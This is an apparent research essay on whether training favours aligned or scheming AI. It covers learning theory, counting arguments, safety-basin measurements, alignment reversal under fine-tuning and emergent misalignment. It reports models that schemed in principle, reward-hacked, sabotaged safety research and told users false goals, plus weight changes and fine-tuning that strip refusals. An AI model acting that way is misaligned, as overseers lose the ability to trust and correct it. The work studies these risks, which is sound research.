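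Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to describe how gradient descent differs from Bayesian sampling. They model late training as something like a particle spreading through porous rock. In open space, a random walker's typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of time, but the weights in their experiments moved more slowly than that late in training. They derive a local distribution that resembles the Bayesian posterior, adjusted for how easily gradient descent can reach each region. Their model assumes large batches and describes how weights settle within an area, but not which area a run reaches.

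Training settings that are not part of Bayesian theory also affect which solution training selects. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum (a term that carries part of each step over into the next). Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to a lower $\lambda$ and better accuracy on new images, even though most of the training losses fell to nearly zero. Developers' choice of optimiser settings can therefore strengthen the bias towards simple solutions.

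### Path dependence

Bayesian learning has low path dependence, in the sense Evan Hubinger developed with Vivek Hebbar, because its result depends on the prior, the data and the loss but not on the route taken to reach it. If training is like this, developers who want a different outcome have to change one of those three things. If training has high path dependence, they may be able to steer it early without intervening later.

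Training runs can learn different functions even when path dependence is low. When Mingard and colleagues trained a network 1,000 times on half of the 128 inputs, it learned many different functions. The theory predicts how often each function appears, so this variation is compatible with it. McCoy's copies of BERT could likewise have been separate draws from one fixed distribution.

Brown and Young's agents are harder to explain this way, because the order of their training targets affected their final preferences. A Bayesian learner would reach the same conclusions from the same data in either order.

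Grokking poses a similar difficulty, because the network starts to generalise without any new data. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) interprets this as a choice between basins. A posterior may favour the basin that generalises, but it doesn't represent training time, so it can't by itself predict how long a network will stay in the other basin.

For language models, the largest departure may be that post-training doesn't start from random weights. Pretraining has already given the model concepts and habits, so a behaviour that would be complicated to build from nothing might need only a small change. Christian and colleagues found that reward models kept value biases from their pretrained versions even after identical training. A prior suited to post-training would have to be centred on the pretrained model, and we can't learn what that prior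 favours from the experiments with random weights.

### Measurements in language models

Researchers know the exact value of $\lambda$ only for certain models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) lists several, including deep linear networks. Even for three-layer neural networks, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only upper bounds on $\lambda$ at points that earlier formulas didn't cover. For language models, researchers have to estimate $\lambda$. They move the weights around the trained solution using noise and gradient steps, and measure how much the loss rises. They have no known values to compare against, so it is hard to tell when an estimate has converged.

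*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) compared estimates of $\lambda$ with how far the Pythia language models could be compressed, for example by storing each weight less precisely. The two were closely related, and for some compression methods the relationship was linear. This supports interpreting $\lambda$ as the amount of information in a network, but it doesn't show that training tends to select networks with less information.

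*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) tries to connect such measurements to the computations inside a large model, such as tracking which brackets are still open. Researchers can repeat the measurements automatically for every component and at every stage of training. But a change in $\lambda$ doesn't reveal which computation changed, so they need another method to identify it.

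Scherlis and Belrose estimate volume directly. They start from a trained network, move its weights in a random direction until its outputs change noticeably, and record the distance. For a network with $N$ weights, the volume is proportional to the average of this distance raised to the power $N$. With 31 million weights, a direction 1% longer than another counts about $10^{134{,}000}$ times as much. Nearly all the volume therefore depends on rare, long directions that a random sample will miss, and the simple estimate is usually millions of orders of magnitude too small. They improve it by sampling flatter directions more often, but they don't know how close they get to the true volume.

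They tested the method on image classifiers, including one they had rewarded for failing on a separate set of pictures. This "poisoned" classifier had a smaller volume than the normal one, even on training pictures where the two behaved alike. They hope that volume estimates could eventually help detect backdoors or scheming.

The experiment with the poisoned classifier is an easy case. That classifier had to learn both its normal task and how to fail elsewhere, so it unsurprisingly contained more information. A model whose goal is good ratings may contain no more information than one whose goal is honesty. The comparison of volumes also depends on timing, because the poisoned classifier had the larger volume for much of training and fell below the normal one only after about 30,000 steps.

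### Counting goals

Carlsmith trusts a looser version of his counting argument more than the strict one about how many goals a schemer could have. In the looser version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still get a high reward, so the possibility deserves real weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

Belrose and Pope think their comparison with failures to generalise answers this version too, since there are also many ways to overfit, that is, to fit the training examples but fail on new ones. They add that such reasoning implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can express more functions, but wider networks usually generalise better.

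Valle Pérez and colleagues cite experiments in which networks generalised well without the standard techniques for preventing overfitting. It is therefore not very convincing to reply that researchers avoided overfitting only after years of work on such techniques, and that nobody has done the equivalent for scheming.

Hubinger's answer, as other commenters on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* recount it, is better. We should count settings of the weights, and many more settings correspond to a simple function than to a complex one. This kind of count correctly predicts that networks generalise, which fits the experiments with random weights. One commenter explains why counting then gives the same result as favouring simplicity. Suppose 100 random bits determine a system's goal. If 60 of them must take particular values to specify helpfulness, the probability of drawing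 that goal is $2^{-60}$. If ten bits are enough to specify "pursue whatever the remaining bits describe", the probability is $2^{-10}$, about $10^{15}$ times as high.

Another reader asked what the counting still contributes once we weight everything by simplicity. If a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. A defender of the argument replied that under every reasonable weighting he could think of, most of the weight falls on goals that people don't want. The reader then asked why the same reasoning doesn't rule out assistants that follow instructions in languages that their instruction training didn't include.

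The strongest response to this is that scheming differs from ordinary errors. A network with the wrong rule for addition will usually get some training example wrong. A capable schemer gives the right answers in training whatever its goal is, so training does not penalize it. The commenter who makes this point accepts that counting arguments provide negligible evidence if systems capable of such scheming are ruled out for other reasons.

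Belrose and Pope give two reasons to think training disfavours scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it sees a chance to succeed. Scheming also seems to need long chains of reasoning, which they expect to be hard to fit into a network that works like a collection of shallower ones. Their critics agree that deception takes more computation than honesty, but think this may have very little effect on which solution training selects. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their reply to the counting argument can't justify a figure that low, because a bad argument for scheming is not evidence against it. The figure therefore has to rest on their claims about inductive bias, which they state only briefly.

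We can restate the disagreement in terms of $\lambda$. Each weight that the data fully determines adds 1/2 to $\lambda$, which makes a solution 1,000 times less probable with a million examples. Suppose an honest system needs 20 such weights to specify its goal. A schemer's goal could vary without affecting its behaviour in training, so the weights that specify it would add nothing to $\lambda$. But the schemer also needs weights that let it recognise training and hide its goal. If that takes 30 weights, the honest system is favoured by $10^{30}$ to 1, but if it takes 10, the schemer is favoured by the same odds.

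The counting argument has some force, but its conclusion depends on numbers that nobody has. In the discussion of *Counting arguments in AI safety*, the post's author similarly accepts that such arguments provide some evidence, but thinks they deserve less weight the further they are from how developers train systems.

### Why no theorem ranks goals

The results on simplicity and volume compare functions, or regions of weight space. To compare goals the same way, we would need to say which weights belong to systems with a particular goal. Nobody has defined "has goal X" as a property of weights that the theory can measure.

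Mingard and colleagues could compare functions because they defined each one by the labels it gives to a finite set of test inputs. We could try to define goals the same way, by presenting a system with a list of situations and recording its choices. Two goals that led to the same choices would count as one. A longer list would distinguish more goals, but it could never include situations that are too dangerous to stage, and a schemer might recognise the rest as tests.

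The alternative is to look for the goal inside the network, but an explicit objective there might not be the system's goal in any useful sense. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If it generated very many plans, it might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. Belrose and Pope don't expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery, although that would also prevent lawsuits. Its behaviour depends on the plans it generates and the classifier's mistakes as well as on the objective.

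Belrose and Pope also doubt that goals are precise enough to rank. A frog snaps at small black dots, which in its surroundings are usually flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection could not have determined whether the frog is aiming at flies or at dots. Belrose and Pope reply that there is no exact fact about this, and that selection only has to produce the right behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet. That is reasonable for frogs, but developers need to know what a system will do in situations where two such goals would lead to different behaviour, and a looser idea of goals doesn't help them predict that.

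Even with a perfect definition, $\lambda$ might not distinguish between the goals that matter. In the model that scores answers by truth and believability, $\lambda$ is the same everywhere on the line of zero loss, so scoring only by truth and scoring only by what the rater would believe have the same loss and are equally simple. Which solution training selects then depends on the prior for a Bayesian learner and on the starting weights for gradient descent.

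## The measured width of capability and safety basins in language models

Learning theory can't yet rank goals, but researchers can measure how far a finished model's weights can move before it stops solving problems or refusing harmful requests. These experiments are the closest to a direct test of the claim that capability has a broad basin and alignment a narrow one. The results don't fit that claim well, because safety behaviour often survived larger random changes to the weights than coding ability did. The experiments also measure robustness after training, not how many training runs end in a basin.

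### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, introduced the idea of a safety basin. They took four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights and moved each one in a random direction $d$:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha d$$

They scaled $d$ separately for each layer, so that $\alpha=0.1$ changes every layer by a tenth of its overall size. Then they gave the changed model 80 harmful requests and counted how many it failed to refuse.

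All four models stayed about as safe close to their original weights, but their safety collapsed almost at once beyond a certain distance, which differed between models. The region before this drop is the safety basin, which was wider for larger models. Capability, measured by exam questions in mathematics, history and policy, was highest at the original weights and fell gradually as the changes grew. So safety had a flat-bottomed basin and capability did not, which is the reverse of what the proponents' picture, taken literally, would suggest.

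The width of a basin depends on how much decline we tolerate. *AsFT* (2025) defines the safety basin as the set of limited changes along two random directions for which

$$S(\theta+\alpha d_1+\beta d_2)\le S_{\text{threshold}}$$

where $S$ is typically the share of harmful requests that succeed. If safety drops as steeply as a step, almost any threshold gives the same width. A gradual decline has no natural width. Suppose an exam score falls steadily from 60% to 25% as $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 0.5. The basin is then 0.03 wide if we tolerate a loss of 2 points, and 0.14 wide if we tolerate 10. The full title of *AsFT* calls the safety basin narrow, but the definition includes no other basin to compare it with.

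The measured width of a safety basin also depends on how refusals are detected. Peng and colleagues searched each response for typical refusal phrases. This test sometimes counted a version of Llama 2 with no safety training as refusing when it was only repeating the safety instructions in its prompt. It would also count nonsense as unsafe, although the researchers report that the changed models still wrote fluently after they stopped refusing.

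The safety basin also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Peng and colleagues score each basin out of 100 for how safe the model remains, on average, across random changes to its weights. One version of Mistral scored 74 with its default system prompt, 21 with no system prompt and 86 with the one written for Llama 2. The original weights were the same in all three cases, so a narrow safety basin may partly reflect the prompt.

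The original weights weren't always the safest. Without a system prompt, some slightly changed versions of Vicuna refused more reliably than the original. Jailbreak prompts that worked on the original Llama 2 or Vicuna could also fail after a small change to the weights.

### A basin for each ability

*Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared several abilities in Llama, Qwen and Mistral chat models. A revised version, *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. Unlike Peng and colleagues, Chen, Dong and colleagues found a basin for capability too. The two groups measured performance differently, which may explain the disagreement.

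They argue that pretraining creates a basin for basic abilities, and that fine-tuning then creates basins inside it for mathematics, coding and safety. A model can therefore leave the coding basin and keep its basic abilities, but if it leaves the basic basin it loses all of these abilities.

In the Llama and Qwen models, the safety basin was as wide as the basic capability basin, and the coding basin was narrower. Safety was narrower than basic capability only in the Mistral model, so only that model matches the picture of a narrow alignment basin inside a broad capability basin. If a narrow basin meant that training rarely produced a property, coding should be harder to instil than safety in the Llama and Qwen models. Yet coding is one of the clearest examples of an ability that many developers' models have acquired.

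The basic basin widened during pretraining and with model size. Chen and colleagues also found wider basins for easier tasks, which makes it hard to compare safety with coding. A model can refuse an obviously harmful request by getting its first few words right, while a program may fail because of one wrong symbol. If a change to the weights lowered the chance that each token is correct from 99.9% to 99%, a program that needs 200 correct tokens would work 13% of the time instead of 82%, but a refusal that depended on a single token would be almost as reliable as before. Coding could therefore have a narrow basin just because its test is stricter, and the safety basin might look narrower if its test required a long series of good decisions.

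### Most directions and the worst direction

A random change is a mild test because it isn't aimed at anything. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish the landscape along most directions from that along the worst one, where a small change does severe damage. They report that fine-tuning intended to damage a model moves its weights in nearly this worst direction, which is why it works so quickly. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning should preserve earlier abilities as long as it stays inside the basin.

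Geometry explains part of the difference. Suppose an ability depends on only one direction in a space of $N$ weights. A random change of length $r$ typically moves the model about $r/\sqrt N$ in that direction. With 7 billion weights, $\sqrt N$ is about 84,000, so a random change has to be roughly 84,000 times as long as a deliberate one to do the same damage. Real abilities depend on many directions, which makes the ratio smaller. Even so, a model can be close to the edge of a basin that looks wide in almost every direction.

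*Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* also proves that the size of the basin limits how much damage any fine-tuning can do, even fine-tuning designed to cause harm. A standard result about random noise shows how such a limit can arise. Let $p$ be a model's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, when we add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight. Let $q$ be the same average after fine-tuning has moved the weights by a distance $r$. Then

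$$q \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $p$ is 0.9 and fine-tuning moves the weights by half of $\sigma$, the new average is at least 0.78. If it moves them by $\sigma$, the guarantee falls to 0.61, and at $2\sigma$ it is only 0.24. A model that tolerates twice as much noise can safely move twice as far.

The limit holds in every direction but covers only short distances. In a model with 7 billion weights, the noise has a total length of about $84{,}000\,\sigma$, while the limit becomes useless after a few $\sigma$. The limit also applies to the fine-tuned model's average score with noise added, so the model could score worse without noise.

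The paper also links a wide basin to robustness against small changes in the input. If a network multiplies an input of 3 by a weight of 2, raising the input to 3.3 has the same effect as raising the weight to 2.2. A model that tolerates changes to its first-layer weights therefore tolerates some changes to its inputs.

### Why a small data set might be undone first

Further training rarely moves a model's weights in a random direction, so we need other evidence on how easily it can undo alignment. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute the fragility of alignment to how little data is usually used for it. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text. A word the model gives a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits to encode, and a word it gives a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, so better prediction means better compression.

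Ji and colleagues consider a model that compresses a large pretraining data set, a small alignment data set and an even smaller set of new examples. As the amount of new data grows, the model gets worse at compressing both of the older sets. They prove that, under certain assumptions, compression of each older set worsens at a rate inversely proportional to the set's size. If the pretraining set is 1,000 times as large as the alignment set, compression worsens roughly 1,000 times as fast for the alignment data as for the pretraining data.

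As a simplified example, suppose a model copies the frequencies in its data. It has seen 10,000 examples of one kind of question and 10 million of another, always with the same answer to each kind. If we add 1,000 examples with a different answer to the first kind, the model will give the new answer 9% of the time, compared with 0.01% if we add them to the second kind instead.

This argument would apply equally to a small data set about cooking. It also assumes that the model compresses all the data sets together, so it doesn't account for the order in which the model learned them. Ji and colleagues consider their assumption about how the data is distributed to be the theory's main limitation.

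Their first experiment tested whether a model moves more easily towards its pretrained state than away from it. They fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three data sets and saved each model at three points during training. Then they trained the later versions on the earlier versions' answers, and the earlier versions on the later versions' answers. In all 27 comparisons, the training loss was lower when a later version learned from an earlier one. The average gap was 0.039 for general instructions and 0.014 for safety data, so the effect was not especially strong for safety. The earlier versions' answers may also have been easier to predict, which would lower the loss even if models had no tendency to return to their pretrained state.

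The second experiment trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples with a desired property, then on a smaller number with the opposite property. One version used positive and negative film reviews, and another used safe and unsafe answers. The desired behaviour declined quickly at first and then levelled off. Models with more of the original training started out better but declined faster, and ended up worse after the reversal. This happened with both film reviews and safety, so it can't be specific to values.

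The result also doesn't fit a simple explanation based on data quantity. If training on smaller data sets is undone first, a model trained on 10,000 good examples should be harder to reverse than one trained on 1,000. Ji and colleagues suggest that the more heavily trained model reverts faster because it is further from its pretrained state. That may be right, but distance from the pretrained state is a different explanation from the size of the alignment data set.

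The reversal was also faster in larger models, among Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and after more pretraining, among TinyLlama versions trained on 2 to 3 trillion tokens. But in the experiments with random changes, larger models and those with longer pretraining had wider basins. A model can therefore become more robust to random changes while its fine-tuning becomes easier to reverse.

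This is the strongest evidence here for the pessimists' view that alignment becomes less secure as models grow. But the finding also applies to the tone of film reviews, and a model with 7 billion weights is small by current standards.

### Separating values from quantity and timing

Safety training usually comes late and uses little data. If the resulting behaviour is fragile, the cause could be the timing, the small amount of data or something about values themselves. Chen and colleagues can't distinguish between these causes because they tested finished chat models without matching the training data behind each ability.

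A better experiment would start from copies of the same pretrained model. Researchers could train one copy to refuse harmful requests and another to follow an arbitrary habit, such as always using metric units, with the same number of examples at the same stage of training. Once both behaviours were equally reliable on tests of similar difficulty, they would measure how much random change to the weights and how much further training each behaviour survived. If refusal were consistently more fragile, that would suggest a problem with safety behaviour itself.

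Researchers would also need to vary the quantity and timing of safety examples separately. One group of models could get the same number of examples early, in the middle or late in pretraining. Another could get different numbers at the same stage. They could then tell whether a wide basin comes from more data or from earlier data.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, came closest to testing the effect of timing. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. Their safety data included harmful passages rewritten to explain the dangers, and examples of polite refusals. They began adding this data to one model at the start of training, to another after 20% and to a third after 60%, using only safe text until then. They trained a fourth model on safe text alone.

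Before any post-training, the models first given safety data 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the safest under ordinary sampling, and the model never given it was the least safe. After harmless fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the models given safety data from the start or from 20% were the safest. Introducing the data earlier seemed to make the safe behaviour more durable, even though introducing it from the start didn't produce the safest model at first. A method that steered the model away from text it recognised as harmful also worked best when safety data was included from the start.

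An earlier start also meant more safety data, because every schedule continued to the end of training. The model given safety data from the start trained on the safety mixture for 600 billion tokens, and the one that began 60% of the way through trained on it for 240 billion. Quantity alone can't explain the results, since the model with the most safety data wasn't always the safest. But the experiment can't show whether the durability after fine-tuning came from early exposure or from the extra data. There was no clear loss of ability. Average scores on seven benchmarks ranged from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the model with safety data from the start scored highest.

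*Alignment Pretraining* tests a broader kind of alignment than refusal. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. For one model, they added synthetic stories, articles and other documents, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. For another, they added a similar amount of text about AI systems behaving badly. For a third, they removed most discussion of AI.

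The researchers then asked what an AI assistant would do in situations involving deception, power or shutdown. Each question offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training. The researchers wrote documents about situations like those in the first set of questions, but not about situations like those in the second.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
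|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The improvement on the second set suggests that the model learned more than the answers to particular questions. The improvement also persisted after post-training. When both models had identical post-training and a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with extra aligned text chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained with ordinary text. The extra text lowered average performance on seven capability benchmarks by at most 4 percentage points.

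These results count against the idea that alignment has to be a thin layer added at the end. They don't show that alignment arises by default, because the researchers deliberately added about 5.5 billion tokens of favourable text. Ordinary discussion of AI had the opposite effect, and the model did better when most of it was removed. The pessimists could therefore be right about default training even if developers can correct the problem with a modest change to the data.

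The comparison with post-training doesn't separate quantity from timing either. The first stage of post-training used about 4 billion tokens, and only about 7% of its conversations concerned safety. Those conversations also dealt mostly with harmful requests from users, while the pretraining documents and the test questions dealt with AI systems seeking power or deceiving people. The extra pretraining text may have worked better because there was more of it or because it matched the test more closely.

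Adding the aligned text only in the last 10% of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so timing seems to have mattered less than one might expect. This makes it less likely that late training always produces weak alignment, at least if it comes before post-training and includes enough relevant text.

The questions measure what a model predicts an AI assistant would do. Nobody has measured how far these models' weights can move before their answers change. The researchers have released the models, so others could apply the same random changes and further training to each one. The models have the same architecture and post-training, so comparing them this way would be much fairer than comparing different companies' chat models.

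## Whether trained good and bad behaviour spreads to new domains

If alignment is one general trait, developers could improve all of it by training any part. A model that learned to be honest about medicine, for example, might also stop cheating at programming. If alignment is a collection of separate habits, developers would have to train each one and would probably miss some. Experiments since 2025 show that trained behaviour can spread well beyond the subject of the training data. But bad behaviour spreads too, so a general trait isn't by itself a reason for optimism.

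### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues (2025) discovered emergent misalignment by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. When they then asked the model a set of open questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with almost none from the original model. Qureshi (2026), who interviewed Evans, gives examples from this line of work, including a model that put Hitler's cabinet on the guest list for a historical dinner party.

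Two controls suggest that the flawed code alone didn't cause the misalignment. Models trained on secure code stayed aligned, and so did models trained on the same flawed code in examples where the user requested it for a computer security class. The difference seems to come from what the examples imply about the assistant.

Rates of emergent misalignment vary a lot between models and data sets. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured a rate of only 4.5% in an open 32-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice. Some of the effect may come from models forgetting earlier safety training. For *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, researchers fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, but so did the most upvoted ones, to a lesser extent.

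A model can learn bad behaviour from training data that contains none. Evans's team fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite soup or composer, that together fitted only Adolf Hitler. The model then gave its name as Hitler and expressed his political views, although the researchers had kept politics out of the data. A developer who checked each example separately would have found nothing wrong.

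### Why the broad change is easier to learn

A model trained on flawed code could learn only to write bad code. In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues investigated why this doesn't happen. They produced a narrowly misaligned model by penalising changes in its behaviour on other subjects, and compared it with a generally misaligned one.

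The general solution was more efficient and more stable. It reached a lower training loss for a given size of change to the weights, and its loss rose less when researchers added random noise to that change.

We can see how a general change might be more efficient with two weights. Suppose a model's tendency to write harmful code is $3g+s$, where $g$ affects its conduct on every subject and $s$ affects only code. The factor of 3 represents a general feature that the model already has and that strongly influences what it writes. Both weights start at 0, and fine-tuning rewards a tendency of 1:

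$$L = (3g+s-1)^2$$

Fitting the training examples would take a change of 1 in $s$ alone or 1/3 in $g$ alone. Gradient descent moves $g$ three times as fast as $s$ and stops at $g=0.3$ and $s=0.1$. The tendency to do harm on other subjects, $3g$, is then 0.9, even though no training example concerned them. A penalty on changes in behaviour on those subjects would hold $g$ near 0, and $s$ would rise to about 1 instead.

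This is the kind of inductive bias that learning theory describes, and here researchers have measured it in language models. It doesn't depend on the behaviour being bad. If a model has a strong general feature for honesty, training it to be honest about one subject should also make it more honest about others.

Evans gives a similar explanation in terms of the assistant's personality. Very few people in the pretraining text plant security flaws in Python programs but are kind and honest about everything else. Suppose wholly malicious characters are 1,000 times as common in the text as characters who are malicious only in Python. If both kinds predict the training examples equally well, the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 in favour of a wholly malicious character. Evans says nobody has a full explanation yet, because neural networks can also learn very specific behaviours.

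### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Researchers in those experiments chose the data in order to change the model, but Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar effect from a faulty reward. They gave a model documents describing ways to exploit a scoring procedure, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where those exploits worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it started to misbehave in other ways.

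When the researchers used the model as a coding assistant on real safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. When users asked about its goals, the model sometimes wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was reward, then told them that it wanted to be helpful and harmless.

This case matters most for the claim about goals, because the Goodfire essay predicts that nearly every training environment will contain errors that a model can exploit. If exploiting one error can change a model's behaviour in general, small mistakes in the reward may do more damage than we would expect from their number.

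MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced the spread with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model to misbehave during training so that it is less likely to misbehave later without the instruction. Like the control with the security class, this suggests that bad behaviour spreads less when someone has asked for it.

### Does training select a character?

Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah (2026) propose the persona selection model to explain these results. On this account, a language model learns in pretraining to imitate a wide range of characters. Post-training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. Training on bad code makes the Assistant more like the kind of character who would write it, so the Assistant also takes on that character's other traits.

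Some direct evidence supports this. OpenAI researchers found features in a model that correspond to toxic characters, and strengthening those features made the model misbehave on a wide range of tasks. Some of the fine-tuned models also wrote in their reasoning that they needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

If the account is right, good traits go together in a model because they go together in human writing. Soares explains convergent capabilities differently, by arguing that the same methods of reasoning work for many tasks. The account might stop applying if later training moved a model far from anything in its pretraining text. Evans suspects that most sophisticated behaviour in today's models comes from personas, but that the drive to maximise reward may not be fully part of the Assistant's character.

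Li and colleagues object that a change of character should show up everywhere, whereas emergent misalignment is stronger on some prompts than on others. They fine-tuned six models on up to four harmful data sets each, 12 combinations in all, and tested them on 822 prompts from real conversations. They also measured how far each prompt was from the training data in the original model's representations. Prompts that were further away produced less harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The correlation was close to zero in the original models and, on average, in models that had been told to act evil instead of being fine-tuned.

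They also changed the format of the training data without changing its content, for example by rewriting medical advice as computer code. Switching formats in either direction cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

Another experiment tested whether different harmful data sets lead to the same internal change. Earlier work had found a common "misalignment direction" in models' representations. Li and colleagues found similar directions for medical and financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77), but not for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised the rate to 15.3%.

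These results rule out a single mechanism that turns any model evil in the same way, and they count against the idea that different kinds of bad training all have the same effect. They don't rule out personas, since a persona could emerge more strongly in situations like those where the model learned it. The correlation of −0.73 may overstate how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because the researchers grouped prompts and picked the best-performing layer of each network.

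### Training on good behaviour

Optimists would expect good behaviour to spread too, as the 2024 essay on why values are easy to learn implies. The largest test is OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, in which Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, corrigibility and care about risks. They had a language model write realistic conversations about each trait in twelve domains, from medicine to creative writing. In one, a director wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots before an important visit in 50 minutes, and a good answer avoids a risky software update to the whole fleet. Each conversation came with its own marking criteria.

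The researchers then trained two models from the same starting point with the same computing power. They trained the first on only standard reinforcement learning data. For the second, they replaced 5% of that data with the new conversations and rewarded the beneficial traits. On conversations held back from training, the second model scored 0.607 and the first 0.406.

The second model also did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that other people had built for other purposes, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The evaluations covered deception, reward hacking, safety and health. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

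A stricter test used conversations about health alone, again as 5% of the training data. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, with an average gain of 11.3 points and one significant decline. Its score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, and its score for avoiding deception in its reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. Conversely, a model trained on the traits without any conversations about health or science still improved on health and mental-health evaluations.

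Training a model on one subject can change its behaviour on subjects that look quite different. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that these subjects may still draw on the same underlying trait. For example, admitting uncertainty about a diagnosis and admitting that a program doesn't work may both draw on a tendency to be honest. They regard this as part of their hypothesis, since it would mean that aligned behaviour depends on a fairly small number of traits.

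### Other explanations for the gains

To test whether the conversations themselves helped, whatever the reward, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness and following instructions. This model didn't improve significantly on any of ten evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved on seven.

A model can also score well by refusing more often. The model trained on beneficial traits refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. On prompts that both models answered, the model trained on beneficial traits still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.110 on average.

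But seven of those 20 evaluations measured the trained traits. On the other thirteen, the average gain was about 0.06. The model scored 0.551 on a test of scheming, against the baseline's 0.549, and scored slightly lower than the baseline on avoiding deception in reasoning. Refusal may be the right response to many of these prompts, but the evidence that the model became more honest when it did answer is weaker than the headline result suggests.

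The model might also have become better at recognising tests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real users' conversations, which should be harder to identify as tests. The model improved on 14 of these, by 3.6 points on average. That implies an average gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The model's awareness of being tested could explain the difference, or real conversations may have left less room for improvement.

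The new model scored 4.7 points higher on difficult science questions and 7.1 points higher on software engineering tasks. According to the Goodfire essay, aligned behaviour slightly reduces a model's performance during training, but any such reduction was too small to see in these results.

### How well the good behaviour lasts

The researchers tried to undo the improvement in two ways. First, they began each conversation with a prompt telling the model to give bad medical guidance. Across five health and mental-health evaluations, the baseline's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the new model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt that encouraged careful guidance helped both models about equally, so the new model hadn't just become less responsive to instructions.

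Second, they fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how far scores fell.

| Evaluation | Model before reinforcement learning | Model trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| OpenAI's rules for model behaviour | 0.27 | 0.16 |

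Both models got worse at medicine, which is what the fine-tuning rewarded. But the bad behaviour spread much less in the model trained on beneficial traits. This contrasts with the earlier finding by Ji and colleagues that models with more safety training deteriorated faster once the training was reversed, although the two experiments used different methods and models.

Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their comparison. The first model had no reinforcement learning, so any long period of it might have made the second model harder to change. They also call for tests with stronger attacks, longer fine-tuning and other model families. If reinforcement learning does make a good character hard to dislodge, it could do the same for a bad one, and they warn against locking in unwanted traits.

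### One factor or many

Another way to look for a general trait is to compare many models on many tests. If alignment were one trait, models that did well on one alignment test would tend to do well on the others. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most, and calculates the share of the variation that this combination explains.

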